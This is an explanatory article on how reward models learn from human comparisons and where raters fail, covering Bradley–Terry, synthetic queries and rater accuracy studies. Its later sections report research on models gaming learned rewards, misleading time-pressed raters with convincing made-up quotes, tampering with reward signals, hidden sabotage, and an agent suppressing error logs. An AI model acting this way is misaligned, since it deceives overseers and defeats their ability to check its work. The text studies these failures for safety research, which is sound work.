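# Which questions human raters can meaningfully answer, and how that limits reward learning

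## How a reward model learns from human answers

Reward learning trains an AI system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their comparisons, and the system then trains to produce whatever the second model predicts people will like. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one of several stages in chatbot training. It handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer stage trains models on tasks where a program can verify the answer.

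Human judgment matters most where no program can check the answers, and its value there depends largely on whether people can check them. A rater can always choose one of two answers, even without being able to tell which is better, and such a choice looks the same in the data as one based on a real judgment.

### Queries, labels and scores

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their home-made bread is dense, and the chatbot produces two answers. Answer A says the dough probably didn't rise long enough and gives a test, which is to press the dough with a finger and wait longer if the dent springs straight back. Answer B is a friendly list of eight general baking tips. A *rater*, a person who judges AI outputs for training or testing, reads both and picks A. The question put to the rater is a *query*, and the recorded answer, "A over B", is a *label*.

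With enough labels, engineers can train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for the kind of response raters tend to pick. The chatbot, called the *policy* in this role, then writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads most of these answers, which makes the method affordable.

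In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe a loop in which a policy acts, people compare pairs of clips of its behaviour, and a reward model updates to fit all the comparisons so far. The three processes run at the same time. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and the average query took three to five seconds to answer. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour to answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same loop to OpenAI's InstructGPT, using about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. The contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

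### The Bradley–Terry model

A label is a choice between two things, whereas the reward model has to output a number for each. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0, the formula predicts that a rater will pick A about 73% of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

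Training uses the raters' labels to adjust the scores that go into the formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave it. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the rater picks B, in which case training then narrows the gap between the scores.

A formula of this kind, which gives the probability of each answer given what the rater values, is called a *response model*. Bradley–Terry makes two strong assumptions. The first is that every output has a single stable score and these scores set the probability of every choice, a condition that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states formally. If raters pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, for example, they must pick A over C about 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct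 Alignment* notes that such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. The assumption also fails when raters differ from one another.

The other assumption is that errors are random. It treats a rater's choice of the lower-scoring answer as the result of a weighted coin toss, with odds that depend only on the gap in scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this assumption on choices made by language models and found, in every combination of model and dataset, inconsistencies that random noise could not explain. That result applies more to AI judges than to people, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that human raters also leaned in one direction.

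Engineers can adjust the formula to allow for random mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, so a reward gap of 5 predicts 94% agreement instead of 99%. Random mistakes mostly just increase the number of labels needed, since they average out over enough of them. But if raters consistently err in the same direction, the reward model learns those errors as if they were preferences, however many labels are collected.

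### Why ordinary outputs are not enough

Suppose the bread query was an exception, and in nearly all the other labelled pairs the better answer was also the longer one. A reward model could then predict the labels very well by counting words. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as its example of a pattern that holds in the training data and fails outside it. The failure appears only when the policy writes answers longer than any that raters saw, and training pushes the policy to do this because longer answers score higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen the result in other experiments, where policies wrote at great length when a short answer would have been better.

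This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining a high score from the reward model without doing what people wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and lists "reward gaming" and "reward overoptimization" among its near-synonyms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term more broadly, counting the exploitation of a learned reward as one mechanism among several, alongside gaming a test suite or tampering with the environment in which a program runs. Only the exploitation of a learned reward matters for what human answers can teach. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. It would probably have scored an answer about dense bread higher if the answer opened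 with an apology.

Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model provided the labels instead, and smaller reward models learned from them. As the policy trained against a small model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. In the simplest set-up, the policy writes n answers and keeps the one the small model scores highest. The large model's score then followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from their starting point. This score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than before training.

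Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model that cannot match human preferences perfectly learns the best fit for the outputs in its data, which is generally not the best fit for the outputs the policy produces later. Even unlimited labels on the original outputs would not fix this. They propose giving more weight to old labels on outputs that the new policy would be likely to write, having judged the obvious alternative, collecting new human comparisons, too slow and costly.

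Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the improvement a policy can achieve grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the KL divergence at which improvement stops by only about 2.3. Their experiments, like Gao's, used a model in place of human raters. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, with no information about which outputs are good, so choosing pairs during training, where the reward model is weakest, may get around this limit.

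Old evidence suggests that the timing of labels matters by itself. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their (simulated) labels at the start of training, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The usual way to limit such behaviour is to penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model, as Ouyang and colleagues did. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

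*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method that invents behaviour for people to label instead of waiting for the policy to produce it. The method looks for cases on which several reward models disagree, cases with very high or very low predicted reward, and cases unlike anything labelled so far. The high-reward cases help catch reward hacking before deployment, because a person can spot terrible behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Queries like these, whose items are created only because they are informative, are called *synthetic queries*. For the bread chatbot, one might be a 4,000-word answer with no useful advice. A single label on it would separate "raters like long answers" from "raters like helpful answers", which a thousand ordinary pairs might fail to do.

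The method has a setting that balances how informative its queries are against how realistic they are. Reddy and colleagues warn that users may be unable to understand the queries if realism is turned off. Their users were simulated, so they did not test this with people.

### Three conditions for a meaningful answer

A reward model can learn something about what a person values from their answer only if the person can recognise what the item shows, can check what matters about it, and has a preference that would be the same if they were asked again. The discussion so far has treated raters as an expensive source of answers without considering these conditions.

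The division into recognising, checking and preferring is one way to sort the evidence, not a standard scheme. It is practical because each part has its own test. Ghafouri and colleagues have a different list, drawn from survey research: raters understand what they are evaluating in the same way, their attitudes are stable, and the interface captures those attitudes without distortion.

Recognition can be measured by showing people each item by itself, before any comparison, and asking them what it is. The *recognition rate* is the share of people whose description matches what the item contains. It would be close to 100% for two answers about bread, and hardly worth measuring, but it might be lower for a two-second clip of a simulated robot. A simpler substitute is to let raters decline to compare. Christiano and colleagues offered a "cannot compare" option and left those comparisons out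 of the data, which works as long as people notice that they are confused and are willing to admit it.

Checking whether an answer is correct is harder. A baker knows whether the finger test for dough works, but someone else may go by how confident the answer sounds. Researchers can test whether raters can tell by using *known-answer items*, which are queries whose correct answer is fixed by how they were made. For example, they can reverse the advice in answer A, so that it says the dough is ready when a dent springs straight back, and count how often raters prefer the original version.

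Many projects already test raters with questions whose answers are known, but mostly to screen out careless workers. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction-following, candidates had to get at least 9 of 10 easily distinguishable pairs right, and the project hired 16 of the 50 people who took the test. Someone guessing at random would pass about once in ninety attempts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, filters its labels partly with an attention question that has a verifiable answer. Passing such tests shows that a rater is paying attention, but it is weak evidence that the rater can spot a mistake in a difficult answer. Testing that ability requires questions with known answers that are as hard as the real queries. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used programming problems and questions about long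 passages, for which the researchers had the correct answers and the raters did not.

The third test is *test–retest agreement*, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when asked the same query again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had first called it "slightly better".

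If a rater favours one response with probability 0.8 and decides afresh each time, their two answers to the same comparison will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The 68% figure is therefore compatible with real but loose preferences, which Bradley–Terry can handle. It is equally compatible with a mixture of firm preferences and pure guesses, which calls for dropping some of the queries. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is around ten points either way.

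Overall preferences can be stable even when individual raters would change their answers from one week to the next. In *LLMAdBench*, random halves of the data gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability above 0.96, but this doesn't show that each rater would give the same answers again. Raters can also do well on one test and badly on another. A rater who always picks the more confident answer will have excellent test–retest agreement but may do badly on known-answer items where the confident answer is wrong.

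### Distance from the data and difficulty for the rater

Researchers call an item *off-distribution* when it is unlike the examples a given model (here, the reward model) was trained on. Whether a person can judge the item is a separate matter. People can judge some off-distribution items but not others, and the same is true of items that resemble the training examples. The table is for a reward model whose training data include plenty of ordinary advice and plenty of fluent proofs.

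| | Easy for the rater | Hard for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the reward model's training data** | An answer about bread that ignores the question | A fluent proof with one wrong step |
| **Far from the reward model's training data** | Gibberish | A long program in a language the rater cannot read |

Gibberish is about as far from the labelled examples as text can get, so the reward model could give it any score. A person can judge it in a second. It also passes the recognition test, if "this is gibberish" counts as a correct description. If the policy is at all likely to drift towards gibberish, asking a rater about it is worthwhile, because the answer is a quick, reliable label where the reward model has no similar examples.

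The proof resembles many examples that raters have already labelled, so several reward models would probably give it similar scores, and a search for examples where their scores differ would miss it. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point does not help, because it could already write fluent proofs before training began. Even if a rater sees the proof, they may well label it wrongly.

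Wen and colleagues use separate notation for the true reward, such as whether an answer is correct, the rating a person gives under time pressure, and the score from a model trained to imitate such ratings. The model's scores diverge from human ratings as answers get further from the training data, and fresh labels can narrow this gap. When questions are difficult, the ratings themselves diverge from the true reward, and fresh labels from the same people, with the same few minutes per question, don't narrow that gap.

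## When generated questions stop making sense to people

Algorithms that generate their own questions predate reward models. Angluin (1988) set out the theory in *Queries and Concept Learning*. An algorithm has to identify an unknown set and can put questions to someone who knows what is in it. In a *membership query*, the algorithm picks any item, and the person says whether it belongs to the set. Angluin's example is poker, where the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. If the algorithm picks a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the answer is "no".

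An algorithm can ask about poker hands that nobody has played. Such membership queries let it efficiently learn some kinds of logical formula that it could not learn (unless P equals NP) just by proposing whole formulas and receiving counterexamples. But poker is a favourable case, because every deal is legal and the rules determine how to classify it. Angluin expected more difficulty with X-rays of possible tumours, because a program would have to simulate an X-ray with exactly the features it needed to ask about. Asking the expert about a general description instead might be more reliable.

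### The blur between a five and a seven

Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried membership queries on people in 1992, using handwritten digits. Their algorithm, described in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, finds the boundary between two categories by repeated halving. It starts with two pictures that have different labels, such as a 5 and a 7, and asks about the picture halfway between them. If the answer is "5", the boundary must lie between the halfway picture and the 7, so the algorithm next asks about the midpoint of those two. Ten answers locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the original pictures.

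This worked very well when a computer program gave the answers. On two artificial problems, ordinary training had stalled at 90% accuracy after 150 hours of computing, but Baum and Lang reached 99% in an hour and a half.

People could not reliably answer the generated queries, a problem Lang and Baum reported in *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, to which people gave very inconsistent answers. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only hybrid characters with no natural meaning.

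The halving procedure suits people poorly because every answer moves the next query closer to the boundary, where people are least sure. One erratic answer there misplaces the boundary by no more than the width of the blur. But the algorithm also needs the boundary's direction, which it finds by nudging the first boundary point, searching again, and repeating until it has enough points to solve for the direction. If the nudges are smaller than the blur, people's inconsistency probably swamps them.

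Better pictures might not have been enough. Angluin and colleagues cite cognitive psychology research showing that people are generally inconsistent about where a concept ends. A well-drawn character halfway between a 5 and a 7 would pass the recognition test, in that everybody could describe it, but people might still disagree about which digit it is.

### Why a search leaves familiar ground

The images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, about 10^1888 such images are possible, and almost all of them look like television static. The digits that anyone might write occupy a tiny part of this space, with gaps between them, so a path from one digit to another usually passes through images that aren't real digits. For example, the average of a 5 and a 7 shows both digits superimposed at half strength.

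An algorithm that searches the whole space for informative items is likely to pick unfamiliar ones, because a model's predictions are least constrained where it has no training examples. Settles suggests that membership queries for language tasks might also produce streams of gibberish.

Raters could reject gibberish from the bread chatbot in a second, because the answer to "Is this a good answer about bread?" was clearly no. Other questions have no clear answer, such as "is this a 5 or a 7?" when the picture is only static, or "which of these is better?" when both responses are gibberish.

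### Letting people say that they don't know

Angluin and colleagues responded to the failure by changing the permitted answers. In their *limited* membership query, the person may reply "I don't know". In the *malicious* version, the person always gives a definite answer, but some answers are wrong. An adversary chooses which items get wrong answers, up to a fixed limit. Repeating a question doesn't help, because the same item always gets the same answer.

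If an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of concepts from wrong answers, then an algorithm can provably also do so from "I don't know" answers. For at least one specially constructed class, learning from wrong answers takes vastly more queries. Both results favour giving raters a way to decline.

The theory allows the finished classifier to give either label to an item that people declined, such as a blur that nobody could identify as a 5 or a 7. This is reasonable for a machine that reads postcodes, because such blurs are rare on envelopes, but it is dangerous for a reward model. If the reward model assigns arbitrary scores to everything that confused the raters, some of those scores will be high, and training will push the policy towards the items that received them. Declined queries therefore still need to be handled, for example with a low default score or a restriction that keeps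 the policy away from them.

Most later work avoided the problem by having algorithms choose queries from a collection of real examples. In a typical result that Settles gives, a classifier learned to sort online posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy when it chose the posts it was least sure about, compared with 73% when it received random posts. Algorithms still invented queries where no person had to answer them. In a 2004 project, a laboratory robot designed and ran experiments on yeast, which either grew or didn't, even when the mixture was odd. Designing experiments this way cost a hundredth as much as choosing them at random.

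Choosing from real examples limits the questions available for reward learning. If the collection contains no 4,000-word answer without useful advice, the algorithm cannot include one in a question.

### Drawing queries from a model of real pictures

A compromise is to create new items with a generative model, a network trained to produce things that resemble real examples. The search then runs over the network's inputs instead of raw pixels, so every image it finds is the output of a network trained on digits.

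Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, returned to 5s and 7s with this method. Their algorithm generated digits as close as possible to the classifier's current boundary, and people labelled them. With 350 labels, the classifier did better on digits from a different collection than one trained on all 11,000 available images, whose accuracy was 70.4%. On new digits from the same collection it did less well, and accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suspect that the algorithm kept generating near-identical digits.

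They had also hoped to train a classifier on cat-like dogs and dog-like cats, but their labellers could not confidently identify most of the generated animals. They switched to cars and horses, whose outlines are easier to tell apart. Even then, some images resembled neither, and the labellers had instructions to label only those they could distinguish. Skipping the rest helps keep the labels accurate, but it also changes which queries get answered, because the search targets images near the boundary between the two classes, and those are presumably the ones people skip most often.

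Huijser and van Gemert, in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, also changed the question. They showed people a row of generated images that gradually turned from one category into another, such as a 0 into an 8 or a shoe into a handbag, and asked where the change happened. A person can answer this without labeling every unclear image in between.

Ten people each marked ten rows from each of three collections. Their marks differed from the average by about one image on street-number digits, about four on handwritten digits, and about nine on shoes and bags. For 8 of the 30 rows, the recorded answer was that nothing changed category, and 5 of those were rows of shoes and bags, where the generated images were worst. In simulations, the method kept its advantage over ordinary labelling with errors of up to about four images, a limit that both sets of digits met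 and shoes and bags far exceeded.

Huijser and van Gemert then compared a person with a simulated annotator over the first ten queries. The simulated annotator produced the better classifier in every collection. With human answers, only handwritten digits showed a statistically significant advantage for marking the change over labelling single images. The method also depends on the annotator seeing a whole row of images at a glance, and Huijser and van Gemert expect it to be tedious for speech or text.

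For text, making small edits to real examples is a more natural way to keep questions familiar to raters. A rater can still read an answer about bread after one of its sentences is changed. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade formalized this idea in 2013 as *local* membership queries, which an algorithm may ask only about items close to real ones.

### How ReQueST invents behaviour

ReQueST, Reddy and colleagues' method for asking people about hypothetical behaviour, applies the generative-model approach to actions over time. It first needs a model of the world, which in their experiments was a network trained on recordings of an agent acting at random. The network learned which starting situations are likely and what tends to follow each action. The probability p(τ) of any clip τ is then the probability of its starting situation multiplied by the probability of each later step. For image-based tasks,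 another network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, and ReQueST searches over those numbers to find queries.

ReQueST also uses four reward networks that start from different random settings and train on the same labels. They predict whether the user would call each moment in a clip good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST then searches for one clip of each of four kinds. The last column of the table describes the clips it produced for a simple car-racing game.

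| Kind of query | What the search maximises | Why ask | Example from car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Disagreement among the four reward networks | The answer is likely to change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High reward | Total predicted reward | The prediction may be wrong, which would invite reward hacking | The car follows the road round a bend |
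| Low reward | Total predicted reward, with the sign reversed | Ordinary behaviour contains few unsafe moments | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Novel | Distance from every clip labelled so far | Early in training, estimates of uncertainty are poor | The car stands still |

The user labels all four clips, the reward networks are retrained, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with what the clips show about the reward model. An agent acts on the learned reward only after this cycle ends.

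If J(τ) stands for whichever quantity the search is maximising, each query is the clip with the largest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The number λ sets the penalty for being unrealistic. Suppose one clip has J = 10 and log p = −200, and a more realistic one has J = 4 and log p = −50. With λ = 0, realism has no effect and the first clip scores higher. The two tie at λ = 0.04, and above that the more realistic clip scores higher. Reddy and colleagues also tested an extreme setting, labeled λ = ∞, in which every step of the clip must match what the world model predicts.

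The best value of λ varied across the three tasks. An intermediate value worked best for handwritten digits, because the classifier started with 5s to 9s and later had to recognise 0s to 4s. It therefore needed queries that differed from its starting data, but not without limit.

In the second task, a dot had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. Of the two settings tried, λ = 0 and λ = ∞, only λ = 0 worked. This was more a check on the software than a discovery, because the task was built so that ordinary behaviour in training would almost never reach the trap. Still, ReQueST used synthetic queries to learn to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, while agents trained on ordinary clips ended up in the trap 75% of the time. The high-reward queries also revealed early on that the reward model had learned to treat up and to the right as good, even far beyond the goal.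 Labels of "neutral" corrected this.

In car racing, the result was the opposite: fully realistic clips worked best. Training and testing used the same kind of track, so there was less to gain from strange situations. Reddy and colleagues report in an appendix that in this game the standard formula produced incomprehensible clips even when λ was high. They fixed this by starting every clip from a real frame and restricting how the world model could fill in the rest.

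The term log p(τ) measures how probable a clip is under a learned model, which is only a proxy for whether a person can understand it. The ReQueST paper opens with the trolley problem, where someone must choose between letting a train hit several people and diverting it towards one. Few people have been in that situation, so a realistic world model would give it a very low probability, yet everyone understands the question. The reverse problem arose in car racing, where heavily penalizing improbable clips did not make the generated clips intelligible.

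None of these experiments could measure comprehension, because the users were simulated. In the two movement tasks, a program applied the true reward rule. For digits, a classifier compared each image with labelled examples and returned a digit however smudged the image was, so it would also have labelled blurred images like Lang and Baum's. The best values of λ therefore reflect how useful the queries were to the learning algorithm when the user is never confused. For human users, the best value would probably be higher wherever unrealistic clips are hard to read, but these results cannot show by how much.

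### ReQueST with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the programs with people. An agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena shown from its own point of view. In one version, it could fall off the edge. In another, it could bump into blocks whose positions controlled its reward. Bumping into them represented an AI tampering with its reward signal.

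Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours walking around the arenas so that a network could learn to simulate them. Labelling took another 10 person-hours. A contractor watched short simulated clips and drew a curve under each, high when the agent was near an apple and at the bottom of the scale when it was near danger. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and 200 more showed behaviour that the current reward model scored highest or lowest.

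In the arena with the edge, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case before it learned not to. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes that contractors made while exploring. The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three and an agent moving randomly ate one. In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent mostly pushed the blocks around, and only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task.

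The simulated video was poor, at only 96 by 72 pixels. Apples shimmered in and out of existence, and longer clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. If a block was out of view at the start, the simulator could later place one in an arbitrary spot. The instructions warned contractors that the video might be blurry or distorted, asked them to do their best, and told them to draw the curve at zero if they couldn't tell what was happening.

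The resulting agent did much better than chance, so the curves must have contained real information, and the contractors evidently understood a good share of what they saw. That share can't be calculated from the data, because a zero could mean either that the contractor clearly saw there was no apple, as with a blank wall, or that they couldn't make out the image. Christiano and colleagues kept such cases separate by offering a "cannot compare" option. The sample of labellers was also tiny, with one contractor for each of the two rounds.

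The experiment also stayed at the realistic end of the trade-off. Clips began from real frames and followed the simulator's own predictions, much like the λ = ∞ setting, and Rahtz and colleagues did not search for clips that were novel or that divided several reward models. The experiment therefore did not test whether people can follow the stranger queries in ReQueST's original design. Even with realistic clips, poor video caused measurable problems. The height of the curves varied from clip to clip, mostly because distances to apples were hard to judge in low-quality footage, and the agent's behaviour was sensitive to the exact height.

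Better video generators should reduce the blur, but the method would still assume that a person can recognise an unsafe situation on seeing it. People can easily recognise the danger in falling off a ledge. Rahtz and colleagues state the assumption openly and doubt that it will hold for future systems that tamper with their rewards in ways people cannot spot.

### Strange items that people can judge

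Experiments on human perception give a more hopeful picture of what people can do with synthetic items. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) tested which image-recognition networks classify images most like people do. Ordinary images were little help because good networks agree on them, so they generated images by adjusting pixels until one network confidently assigned the image to one category and another network assigned it to a different one. This is similar to ReQueST's search for disagreement, but the aim was to choose between finished models rather than train a new one.

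People viewed hundreds of these images, some based on handwritten digits and others on small photographs of objects, and rated how likely each category was to be present. Unlike a forced choice between 5 and 7, this format lets people answer that nothing is there. The ratings separated the networks well. Models that had learned what images in each category look like predicted the ratings best, but no network fully explained them. People's reactions to these odd images therefore had a consistent structure that the networks missed, and a reward model would need to learn from that structure.

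*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2023) later did the same with text, comparing nine language models by asking people which of two sentences was more likely to occur. Some pairs contained a natural sentence and an altered version, with words replaced until one model rated the new version much less likely than the original and another rated it at least as likely. People could answer these questions even when a sentence was odd, because they were being asked to judge its oddness. GPT-2 matched their choices best, but it still rated as likely some altered sentences that people found implausible.

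In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess the labels that recognition networks gave to images designed to fool the networks. Some of the images were patterns that earlier researchers had called totally unrecognisable to people. In the first experiment, which offered two labels for each image, 98% of participants picked the machine's label more often than chance. Participants as a group also did so for 94% of the images. The effect appeared across eight experiments and five sets of images.

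Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) challenged this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They reanalysed the data, ran five new experiments, and found that agreement was much weaker and more variable. It depended on which images the experimenters selected and which alternative labels they offered, and it disappeared for some well-known methods of generating the images. The number of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how far they beat it. Someone who sees a vague orange texture can pick "basketball" over "piano" without seeing a basketball.

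Weak impressions of this kind could still train a reward model, but each query would need more raters. If raters independently choose the right answer 60% of the time, it takes about 65 of them for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, three are enough. A synthetic query that people can barely make out must therefore be far more informative than a clear one to be worth the extra answers. This also assumes that the same misleading texture doesn't fool most of the raters.

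## When raters cannot see what is wrong with an output

A careful rater can see that an image halfway between a 5 and a 7 is a blur and decline to answer, but a chatbot answer with an invented reference looks just like one with a real reference. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the difference shows only when someone checks, and that projects collecting preferences skip the check because it is expensive. A query comparing two such answers passes the recognition test, and the rater may have a stable preference for real references, but the label can still be wrong because the rater could not tell which answer had them.

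Raters can miss a fault because the subject is too difficult, the text is too long, they have too little time, or they never see the evidence. More time helps with a long text, but not when an agent has left the relevant line out of a log.

### Judging answers against the clock

Wen and colleagues measured how often people miss such faults and how training a policy for approval changes that rate. In their reading task, raters saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), a question, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on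 their own test cases. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

The raters judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the raters, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

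| Task and reward | Rater errors, before → after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters in the first row ended up doing worse than chance on the reading task, where random guessing would give a 50% error rate. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

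Carelessness does not explain the increase in errors. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible raters cannot account for the result either, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the set-up.

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and its made-up quotes and statistics were more convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to read. Raters therefore relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the resulting model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

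The official answers to the reading questions came from groups of people who had no time limit. People can therefore answer them, but many of the questions take longer than three minutes. A rater in a hurry may be close to guessing on a question they could answer meaningfully with more time.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faults without people, using a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats this kind of result as a failure to transfer between tasks, which leaves open whether the model's activity contains some trace of the fault.

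### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found problems with the training. In the reading task, the reward models were not given the story that the questions were about, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy was given only about the first 480 tokens of each story, which in 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. When they repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

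They then fixed the set-up with the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model that could take in a whole story, showed the story to both the policy and the reward model, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer language model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

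Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two set-ups. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions given to the policy were cut off. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, because people in a hurry cannot check long passages either. The original paper did not mention that the information was limited.

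The criticism does not affect the finding that raters made errors on 41–43% of the reading questions before any reinforcement learning, because that figure does not depend on what the reward model was given. Errors did increase after training, but the grader used in training could not check anything, so the increase is weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval raises errors as much. The repaired experiment is more useful for understanding reward learning, because giving the right answer became a good way to earn reward once the grader was given the story.

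### Newer measurements

Later studies have tested people on a wider range of material, mostly with crowd workers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 of them to check sentences written by Google's Gemini by researching them online. Individual raters matched the expert label 75.1% of the time, and majority votes did so 80.6% of the time.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 people items with known answers from nine datasets. Majority votes were right on 44% of graduate-level science questions and 13% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. On SHADE-Arena, a set of records of AI agents that may be sabotaging their task, majority votes were right 42% of the time, no better than the 44% that individuals scored. People spotted warning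 signs familiar from everyday fraud but missed sabotage hidden among routine operations. They did much better on conversations in which an AI might be pursuing a hidden agenda, scoring 83%, about the same as GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

None of these raters were specialists, and Xu and colleagues expect that experts could do very differently on the science questions. It is less clear that expertise would help with the agent records, because a programmer would understand more of the commands than a crowd worker but would still have to notice one harmful step among many ordinary ones. The 42% is a rough estimate because the test included only 64 agent records.

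### A log that leaves out the error

Sometimes the rater has enough skill and time, but what they see does not reveal the fault. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log of its work. The agent can stop, attempt the installation with normal logging, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. If a suppressed attempt fails, the log shows nothing, just as if the agent had never tried.

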